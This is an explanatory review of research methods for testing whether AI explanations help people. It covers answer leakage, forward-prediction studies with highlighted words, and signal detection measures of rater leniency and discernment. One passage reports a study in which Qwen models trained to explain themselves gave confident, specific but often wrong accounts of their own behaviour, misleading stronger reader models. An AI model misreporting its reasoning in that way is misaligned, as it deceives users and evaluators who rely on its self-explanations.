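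The paper proposes a correction for tests of whether explanations help a reader predict an AI's answers. Researchers first separate the explanations that leak the answer, meaning the reader can guess it from the explanation alone, from those that don't. They then measure how much the explanations help in each group and give the two groups equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy by 40 points, while the other ten lower it by 10. The corrected estimate is a gain of 15 points, compared with 35 if every explanation counted equally.

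- Ordinary average: 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 10 = 35 points
- Adjusted average: (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 points

The adjusted figure stops the leaky explanations from dominating, but *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that the method can fail when leakage is very common. If 97 of the 100 explanations leaked, half of the score would depend on the other three.

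In a study with people, researchers should test for leakage by showing one group both the case and the explanation, because the sentence about avocados reveals the answer only to someone who can see the two meals. People may also guess the AI's recommendation from their own knowledge, so a second group should see only the case. If the first group guesses the recommendation correctly 90% of the time and the second 60%, the explanation reveals a lot about the recommendation.

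The people who guess the recommendation should not also rate the explanations, because guessing would draw their attention to what the researchers want to hide. The guess also comes after the explanation, so adjusting for it would cause the same problems as adjusting for any other post-treatment variable.

Dropping every explanation that leaks the recommendation would not help much, because strong reasons tend to point clearly to a conclusion, so most of the remaining explanations would be weak or vague. Leakage can also make a comparison unfair. If method A gives clearer reasons than method B, more people will work out A's recommendations, and agreement will affect A's ratings more. When the test shows a lot of leakage, it is safer to assume that participants know the recommendation and control for agreement in another way, such as randomly assigning which side the AI takes.

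Participants may also look for what researchers have hidden. In *Show me the evidence*, a study of AI-supported fact-checking, Warren (2026) deliberately left out the names of the sources, but participants' comments suggest that they tried to work out how reliable the sources were anyway.

Automated tests have the same weakness. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human participants in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The models had to predict how another AI system would classify a text, for example by the writer's emotion or a person's job. To stop the models from relying on general knowledge, the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0".

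Poché and colleagues then added a dummy explanation that linked "Class 0" to the word "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method of the same type, although it gave no information about how the AI had classified the text. They recommend including a dummy whenever researchers hide the names. A study with people could also include an explanation that only hints at the recommendation. If a real method does no better than the hint, its reasons may add nothing beyond it.

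### Questions on which nobody has an opinion

Researchers can avoid prior opinions by inventing a subject that participants have no beliefs about. González and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Slack and colleagues about recipes and medicines for aliens. In a made-up example, participants might learn that medicine B treats green spots and medicine C treats fever, and then read that an alien should take medicine B because it has green spots. They can then judge whether the explanation is clear and whether the conclusion follows from the rules.

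But participants can judge little else, because they know only what the researchers tell them about alien medicine. Someone reading about a real medicine might know that it is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and rightly criticise an explanation that ignores this.

Disguising the names of the facts has a similar effect. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked 242 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw two facts about each person, a prediction from a simulated AI system, and which fact had more influence on that prediction. Of the participants, 136 saw the facts labelled "age" and "education", and the other 106 saw them labelled "feature A" and "feature B".

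Participants gave the same answer as the AI 70.64% of the time with disguised names and 54.32% of the time with ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues call this agreement, but they measured it after participants had seen the prediction and explanation, so it is closer to acceptance.

Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation of how a model reached its answer can't show whether the answer is wrong unless the reader has some outside knowledge. For example, a reader who sees that the AI relied on age can object that education matters more, but has no grounds for objecting if the explanation only mentions "feature A". The AI's prediction is then the best clue available, so following it can be quite sensible.

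However, the size of the increase depends on which predictions people saw. Each participant judged eight profiles, either of people in their twenties with a master's degree or of people in their late forties who had only been to middle school. Most people would expect the graduates to earn more. The researchers had the AI predict the opposite for half the profiles, which gave the group with ordinary names many reasons to disagree.

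| | Answers that matched the AI's |
|---|---|
| **Disguised names, all predictions** | 71% |
| **Ordinary names, all predictions** | 54% |
| **Ordinary names, predictions that fit common expectations** | 87% |
| **Ordinary names, predictions that went against them** | 24% |

The last two rows are averages calculated from the published figures for the 70 participants who said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. These participants followed the AI more often than the disguised-names group did when the AI's predictions seemed plausible, and much less often when they didn't. So removing opinions increases deference relative to people who would have disagreed with the AI, but probably not relative to those who would have agreed.

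Disguising feature names also keeps people from judging whether a reason is good. Among the 70 participants, 91% of answers matched the AI's when it made an expected prediction because of education, but only 84% did when it made one because of age, which participants considered less important. People who see only "feature A" can't make that distinction. Without opinions about the features, they might give good and bad explanations similar scores, which would be free of agreement bias but not very informative.

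### Predicting an AI system that defies expectations

González and colleagues kept real questions and ordinary words, but designed a reading test in which knowing the right answer didn't help. People used highlighted words to predict a language model's answers, a task called forward prediction. It measures how much an explanation helps people predict the model, whether or not they like the explanation.

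When a model is usually right, participants can ignore the explanation and predict the model's answers by working out the correct ones. The researchers therefore also used the last-word model, which looks for the last word of the question. One question was when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. A person would look for a date, but this model would look for the word "recorded".

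The researchers chose which words to highlight using one of two methods. A language model turns each word into numbers and calculates a score for each possible answer. The plain *gradients* method measures how much the score would change if one word's numbers changed very slightly. Words with a large effect on the score count as important.

Plain gradients can miss a word that has already had its full effect. Suppose a word raises the score by 1 point for each unit of evidence it provides, up to 1 point, and it provides 2 units. A slight change from 2 units doesn't affect the score, so plain gradients give the word an importance of 0. *Integrated gradients* starts from a blank input and averages the effect of small changes along the way to the real one. Here, the effect is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the 2 units gives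 the word an importance of 1, which is the full amount it added to the score.

Integrated gradients therefore has a theoretical advantage, but that doesn't guarantee that people will find its highlighting more useful. González and colleagues highlighted the ten most important words by each method. They recruited 123 people online, each of whom made about 35 predictions and saw the model's real answer after each one. The results leave out the first 15 predictions as practice:

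| | Predicted the model's answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model, no highlighting** | 45% | 46% |
| **Accurate model, integrated gradients** | 84% | 88% |
| **Accurate model, plain gradients** | 79% | 81% |
| **Last-word model, no highlighting** | 16% | 48% |
| **Last-word model, integrated gradients** | 58% | 22% |
| **Last-word model, plain gradients** | 69% | 6% |

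Without highlighting, people predicting what the last-word model would choose gave the correct answer three times as often as the model's answer, even though they kept seeing its actual choices. Both kinds of highlighting helped people notice the pattern. The better method differed between the two models, so a researcher who tested only the accurate model would have picked the method that was worse at revealing strange behaviour.

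But this reversal depends on leaving out the practice predictions. An appendix gives the results for all 35:

| | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate model, practice left out** | 84% | 79% |
| **Accurate model, all predictions** | 71% | 82% |
| **Last-word model, practice left out** | 58% | 69% |
| **Last-word model, all predictions** | 34% | 64% |

With every prediction included, plain gradients were better for both models. Leaving out practice is reasonable, but the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing that accuracy rose at around 15 examples. Each group also had only about ten people, so a few unusually careful or careless participants could have changed which method did better. The safer conclusion is that the comparison between the methods depends on the model, because plain gradients did relatively better with the last-word model in both analyses.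 Without the practice examples, they led by 11 points with that model and trailed by 5 with the other. With every prediction included, they led by 30 and 11 points.

The researchers also added misleading sentences to some passages. These sentences can fool a language model but usually not a person, and adding them made the accurate model harder to predict. People who saw plain gradients gave the correct answer 60% of the time and the model's answer 49% of the time, which suggests they still relied partly on their own knowledge.

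### Choosing the better of two models

In a second experiment, González and colleagues showed 48 people the highlighting from two models side by side and asked which would perform better in general. One was always the accurate model. The other was either the last-word model or a fairly good one that scored about 20 points lower than the accurate model on a standard 100-point measure.

| Accurate model compared with | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
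|---|---|---|
| **Last-word model** | 89% chose correctly | 95% chose correctly |
| **Fairly good model** | 85% chose correctly | 52% chose correctly |

Guessing would give 50%. The small difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the difference in the second row is large. Both methods would have passed the easy test, in which one model's highlighting was obviously strange. Only the harder comparison, between two plausible models, showed that people could learn almost nothing from integrated gradients about which model was better.

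Prior opinions were less useful in the harder comparison, but participants could still favour the model that highlighted the words they would have chosen themselves. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in this comparison complained about irrelevant words, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. As González and colleagues point out, those words may have influenced the model, in which case an engineer might have found them informative.

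### Later tests with language models

The models in those experiments were small by current standards, and the explanations were only highlighted words. More recent studies have tested written explanations from language models, usually by asking how the model's answer would change if the question changed.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023. Participants saw a yes-or-no question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and GPT-4's answer. They then predicted its answer to a changed version, such as one about a sports car, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The researchers told them to predict the model's answer, not give their own.

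Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the question a second time. But as in the sentiment study by Schuff and colleagues, the explanations changed people's impressions of the model more than their ability to predict it.

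The benefit also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but were much less helpful for predicting its medical suggestions.

Newer models don't necessarily explain themselves better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two models in the Qwen family, using five other language models as readers. The explanations did not help any reader predict what the Qwen models would do. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain their behaviour, the explanations helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

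Language models used as readers can also rely on prior knowledge, as people did with the accurate model. Poché and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of right and wrong classifications, so a reader that always gave the correct class would match the AI 50% of the time. Without explanations or examples, the readers matched it more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts. They apparently made many of the same mistakes as the AI, so they could predict those mistakes without learning anything about the AI.

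Explanations then made little difference. One method linked dentists to "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "professor" and "Ph.D." as evidence against the class. Readers scored 71.2% with either method in a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons. These readers were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so larger ones may behave differently. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the AI's errors and using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, which is close to what González and colleagues did with the last-word model.

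Researchers also cannot assume that language models will respond to explanations as people do. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, even though there were just two possible answers.

### Real uses that these designs resemble

Although none of these designs matches the usual case of reading advice and deciding whether to take it, each is close to something people do with AI systems:

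| Design | Similar real use |
|---|---|
| **Explanation only** | A nutrition app that points out what is in a meal but doesn't say what to eat |
| **Several candidate answers** | A naturalist comparing the possible matches that an identification app suggests |
| **Evidence for and against** | A doctor using a system that lists the findings for and against each diagnosis |
| **Invented subject** | A patient reading about a rare disease they had never heard of |
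| **Disguised names** | An analyst checking for fraud in data whose column names have been replaced with codes for privacy |
| **Predicting an unusual model** | A developer looking for cases where a model relies on a shortcut |
| **Choosing between two models** | A hospital deciding which of two systems to buy |

A study resembles real use most closely when its participants also have the same knowledge as the real users. A developer who has spent months with a model may get much more from integrated gradients than someone who has seen 15 examples. The parent who asks a chatbot about a promotion fits none of the rows, because the parent can see the recommendation and already has a view about the job.

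## Telling leniency from the ability to spot a bad explanation

When people who disagree with a recommendation give its explanation a low rating, they may be stricter with every explanation, good or bad. They may also be better or worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. Average ratings can't separate these possibilities, so researchers have to include some explanations they already know are good and some they know are bad.

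In this invented example, people read equal numbers of good and bad explanations and approve or reject each one:

| | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People who agree with the recommendation** | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| **People who disagree, if they are only stricter** | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| **People who disagree, if they are less discerning** | 45% | 35% | 40% |
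| **People who disagree, if they are more discerning** | 75% | 5% | 40% |

(The percentages for good and bad explanations in the first two rows come from an illustration in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* by Wolfe and Kurby (2016).)

A study that recorded only the last column would find the same 20-point gap in all three cases. But if people who disagree are less discerning, a study with many of them could miss a real difference between two explanation methods. If they are more discerning, as selective scrutiny predicts, people who agree are more likely to miss that difference.

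### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone sounded. Applied to explanations, the theory assumes that each one seems more or less strong to the reader. Good explanations seem stronger than bad ones on average, but some bad ones seem stronger than some good ones. The reader approves any explanation that seems stronger than some threshold. *Discrimination* is how far apart good and bad explanations seem on average, and *response bias* depends on where the reader sets the threshold.

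Researchers calculate leniency and the ability to spot a bad explanation from two numbers. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of good explanations that people approve, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of bad ones they approve.

- Discrimination: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- Response bias: C = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.25 and 80% into 0.84. Percentages below 50% give negative values, so 40% becomes −0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84. For the first two rows of the example:

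- People who agree: d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09, and C = −(0.84 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.29
- People who disagree but are only stricter: d′ = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09, and C = −(0.25 − 0.84) / 2 = +0.29

A d′ of 0 means people can't tell good explanations from bad ones at all, and a higher C means they are stricter. Here, disagreement changed how strict people were but not how well they could tell good explanations from bad ones. In the other two rows, d′ is 0.26 and 2.32.

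C is only useful for comparisons. Wolfe and Kurby point out that a score of 0 doesn't mean someone is unbiased, because nobody knows what share of explanations that person would normally approve. The scores of −0.29 and +0.29 therefore don't show whether one group is too lenient or the other too strict. Rates of 0% and 100% are also a problem in practice, because they make z infinite. A common fix is to count half an approval, so that 0 out of 5 becomes 10%.

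The formulas also work on published percentages. In the bird-identification study by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw GradCAM explanations accepted 72% of the AI's right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. Those rates give a d′ of 0.14 and a C of −0.51, so participants were lenient and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. But these scores measure how well they judged the AI's answers, and people could be better or worse at judging its explanations.

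### Arguments about spanking and television violence

Wolfe and Kurby used this method on short written arguments. They first asked students how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child and that watching television violence causes real violence. Later, the students read 20 one-sentence arguments on each topic, half for the claim and half against it. Half of the arguments on each side were sound, meaning that the reason supported the argument's conclusion. One sound argument was that spanking is ineffective because families who spank young children spank them just as often later. One unsound argument was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males.

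The students had to call an argument "acceptable" if the reason supported the claim and "flawed" if it didn't. Wolfe and Kurby ran the experiment three times:

| | Students | Did belief affect d′? | Did belief affect C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 40, all with clear opinions | No significant effect on either topic | Yes, on both topics |
| **Experiment 2** | 118, some with neutral opinions | No significant effect on either topic | Yes, on both topics |
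| **Experiment 3** | 173, all with clear opinions | No significant effect on either topic | Yes, on both topics |

Students were more willing to accept arguments for claims they believed, whether or not the reasons were good. In the second experiment, the correlation between belief in spanking and C was −0.42 for arguments in favour of spanking and +0.24 for arguments against it. Students with neutral opinions were no better at spotting unsound arguments than students with firm ones, which counts against the idea that having an opinion impairs people's judgment in general.

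In the third experiment, the students also answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those with higher scores discriminated better (correlations of 0.21 to 0.29), but there was no evidence that their beliefs affected C any less. A researcher who recruits raters who reason well may therefore get more accurate ratings that are just as biased.

These experiments are the best evidence here that disagreement makes people stricter without changing their discernment, but they could have missed a small effect on d′. On each topic, a student judged only five sound and five unsound arguments per side, so individual scores were rough. The arguments were also much shorter than most AI explanations.

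Some of the strictness may have been reasonable. Wolfe and Kurby asked whether the reason supported the claim, not whether it would support the claim *if it were true*. One sound argument for spanking cited "methodologically sound studies" showing that it reduces aggression. A student who doubted that such studies exist might therefore have called the argument flawed.

### When two analyses of the same data disagree

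In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a 2023 conference abstract by Deans-Browne and Singmann, whether belief affected people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones depended on the analysis. Participants rated their belief in political claims from 1 to 7 and the strength of good and bad arguments for them from 1 to 6. Using a linear model of the raw ratings, the researchers found no evidence that belief changed the gap between good and bad arguments. They then reduced each strength rating to "good" or "bad" and applied signal detection theory. In this analysis, people told good arguments from bad ones better the more strongly they believed the claim, the opposite of what selective scrutiny predicts.

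The analyses can disagree because they measure discernment on different scales. A linear model uses percentage points, while signal detection theory uses standard deviations on a bell curve, where a step from 75% to 95% is much bigger than one from 40% to 60%. Suppose people who disagree with a claim approve 60% of good arguments for it and 40% of bad ones, while people who agree approve 95% and 75%. The gap is 20 points in both groups, but d′, the signal detection measure, is 0.51 in the first and 0.97 in the second. Something like this may have happened in the political data, if people approved most arguments for claims they believed.

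The choice of model can also create a difference in the other direction. Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues (2015), in *Better but still biased*, gave 191 students syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The first three columns below give the published acceptance rates and the gaps between them, and the last two apply the formulas to those rates:

| | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Gap | d′ | C |
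|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Believable conclusion** | 84% | 61% | 23 points | 0.72 | −0.64 |
| **Unbelievable conclusion** | 63% | 33% | 30 points | 0.77 | +0.05 |

By the gaps, the students reasoned noticeably better about unbelievable conclusions. By d′, they reasoned about equally well and were just much stricter.

For decades, psychologists had mostly compared the gaps between hit and false alarm rates. Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this method in 2010, as Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) recount in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. Comparing gaps assumes that greater leniency adds the same number of percentage points to both rates. To test this, Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the very confident "valid" answers as acceptances mimics a strict threshold, and adding the less confident ones step by step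 mimics more lenient thresholds. Each step gives a new pair of hit and false alarm rates. If the assumption were right, these pairs would form a straight line on a graph, but they formed a curve. Believable and unbelievable syllogisms fell on the same curve, so Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changed people's willingness to say "valid" but not their ability to reason.

Klauer and Kellen disputed Dube and colleagues' claim, and Trippas, Kellen and colleagues later combined 22 studies with 993 participants. Discrimination was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. This supports Dube and colleagues' claim for people on average. But there is evidence that people able or inclined to think analytically discriminate better when a conclusion is unbelievable, so an average difference near zero may hide real effects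 in some people.

The cigarette problems fit this account less well. When the conclusion was believable, the students accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often, so d′ was zero, compared with 1.30 for unbelievable conclusions. A difference like that would remain under any model, although it comes from only 24 students.

The simplest form of signal detection theory, which the combined studies supported, is equivalent to a *probit regression*. This resembles the regression for ratings described earlier, but it predicts z of the chance that someone approves an explanation:

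z(chance of approval) = β₀ + β₁Q + β₂A + β₃(Q × A)

*Q* is 1 for a good explanation and 0 for a bad one, and *A* is initial agreement, as before. For the groups that differ only in strictness, the values are:

| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **β₀** | −0.84 | z of the false alarm rate among people who disagree |
| **β₁** | 1.09 | d′ among people who disagree |
| **β₂** | 0.59 | Extra leniency among people who agree |
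| **β₃** | 0 | Difference in d′ between the groups |

Researchers should add terms for participants and items to the model, because Trippas, Kellen and colleagues found that pooling everyone's answers distorted their results. For ratings from 1 to 7, an ordered version of the model puts a threshold between each pair of neighbouring scores, so researchers don't have to cut the scale into "good" and "bad".

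### A stricter threshold or a weaker impression

A difference in C has two possible causes. People who disagree may demand more from an explanation before they approve it. Or they may have the same threshold as everyone else, but find every explanation, good or bad, weaker. The standard model can't separate these two causes, because raising the threshold has the same effect as lowering how strong every explanation seems.

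In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) used syllogisms to test whether belief changes how strong an argument seems or the threshold for accepting it. In one experiment, 38 students judged a mixture of believable and unbelievable conclusions. In the other, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. The researchers reasoned that if believable arguments merely seemed stronger, students who saw only those arguments would adjust their threshold to match, and both groups would accept about the same share. But the effect of belief was as large as in the first experiment, so they concluded that belief moves the threshold.

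This depends on people basing their threshold on the arguments they are shown. If students already have a fixed idea of how strong a valid argument should seem, the effect would persist under either explanation.

Reasonable distrust of an AI's claims can make both good and bad explanations seem weaker, which would raise C without changing d′. A difference in C therefore doesn't measure agreement bias alone, though it comes closer if participants must accept the stated facts as true.

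### The Argument Evaluation Test

Signal detection theory sorts explanations into good and bad, but many are somewhere in between. The Argument Evaluation Test, which Stanovich and West published in 1997, uses degrees of quality. According to Wolfe and Kurby, participants give their opinions on 23 topics. On each topic, they read an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal to the counterargument, and rate how good the rebuttal is. Experts rate the same rebuttals.

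The researchers then run a separate regression for each participant across the 23 topics:

rating = baseline + *a* × (experts' rating) + *b* × (participant's prior opinion)

Suppose one person's ratings rise by 0.6 points for each extra point from the experts and by 0.1 for each extra point of agreement. For another person, the figures are 0.2 and 0.5. The first person judges mainly by quality and the second mainly by agreement. Stanovich and West used the weight on the experts' ratings, *a*, to measure how well someone reasons independently of belief. The baseline accounts for general generosity, so a harsh rater can still have a high *a*.

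Stanovich and West found that the quality of a rebuttal and a person's own opinion each helped predict how that person rated it. People whose ratings followed the experts' more closely were also less influenced by their own opinions. Wolfe and Kurby found no consistent link between d′ and belief-driven changes in C. The difference may be partly arithmetic, because when quality explains more of a person's ratings, less is left for opinion to explain. The tasks also differed, since judging the quality of a rebuttal involves more than judging whether one reason supports one claim.

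The equation has no term for an interaction between quality and opinion, so it doesn't show whether people are worse at judging quality when they disagree. Researchers could add one, but 23 ratings are too few to estimate it reliably for one person.

### Using these methods on AI explanations

Researchers could write a good and a flawed explanation for each recommendation. For the promotion example, they might use:

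| | Good explanation | Flawed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Decline** | You want more time with your children, and the job takes 15 more hours a week | Many parents talk to their children about work |
| **Accept** | Your debts worry you, and the raise would clear them in two years | The firm has promoted three other people this year |

Each participant would make an initial decision, read one of the four explanations, and say whether the reasons, if true, support the recommendation. After many dilemmas, the researchers would calculate d′ and C separately for cases where participants had agreed with the AI and cases where they hadn't. Having the AI side with or against participants at random would make the two sets of cases easier to compare. To use Stanovich and West's method, the researchers would write explanations of varying quality and collect ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

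The study would need to be fairly large. If people approved explanations at the rates in the first two rows of the opening example, and each group judged 500 good and 500 bad ones, the margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about 0.24, and wider after allowing for repeated judgments by the same people. The flaws also need to be subtle enough that some people miss them, because everyone would reject an obviously bad explanation such as "decline, because Tuesday follows Monday".

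What d′ measures depends on the kind of flaw in the bad explanations. If they give irrelevant reasons, d′ measures how well people notice a lack of support. If they contain false statements, it measures how well people know the facts. If they don't reflect the AI's actual reasoning, d′ may be close to zero for everyone.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) applied signal detection theory to decisions made with AI advice, but they did not study the quality of explanations. They recruited 290 people online, who looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help from AI, some saw recommendations from a simulated system that was right 70% of the time, and some explored evidence without a recommendation.

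Recommendations lowered C by 0.19 compared with no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly in C from those without AI, and d′ did not differ significantly between any of the conditions. So the recommendations made people more willing to say that a theme was present, without making them better at detecting one. A hit in this study was finding a real theme, whereas in a study of explanations it would have to be approving a good explanation. The researchers would also need to know whether participants had already agreed with the AI.

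### Who decides which explanations are good

Both methods need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the participants. When the question is whether reasons support a recommendation, the most straightforward option is to build in the flaws, as Wolfe and Kurby did. Another option is to use written criteria. Hoffmann and Catrambone argue that it is at least possible to identify objectively bad arguments, and they offer eight criteria with instructions for applying them.

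Stanovich and West used the median rating of eight experts as their standard, according to *How to test rationality?*, an online forum discussion that quotes their paper. The median for one argument was 1.5, between "weak" and "very weak", but a participant in the discussion objects that there is too little information to judge that argument fully. A median can hide this sort of doubt, so researchers should also report how much the experts disagreed, and perhaps drop the arguments that divided them most.

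Experts also need to know the subject of the explanations they judge. The magazine The Psychologist describes research in which psychologists judged arguments better than students did, but the arguments were at least partly related to the psychologists' own field. Their skill may not extend to advice about promotions or loans.

A more serious problem arises if the experts share an opinion about the recommendation. Suppose there are ten explanations for declining a promotion and ten for accepting it, and five of each are actually good. The experts all favour declining. They rate seven of the explanations for declining as good, including two poor ones, but only three of the explanations for accepting, missing two good ones.

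A fair reader would approve the ten explanations that are really good. But that means approving only eight of the ten the experts called good and two of the ten they called bad, for a d′ of 1.68. By the experts' standard, the reader also seems biased towards accepting the promotion. A reader with the same bias as the experts would get a perfect score. Adding more experts who share that bias would make the standard look more reliable without making it fairer.

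Researchers should therefore record the experts' own opinions and recruit people from both sides. If they can't, they can have the experts rank the explanations for each recommendation separately and count the top five in each list as good. This works if the experts' opinion only makes them more lenient towards one side, because the five good explanations for declining would still rank above the poor ones. It fails if the opinion also makes them worse at telling those explanations apart. Researchers can check for this by asking a few experts who favour accepting to rank the same lists.
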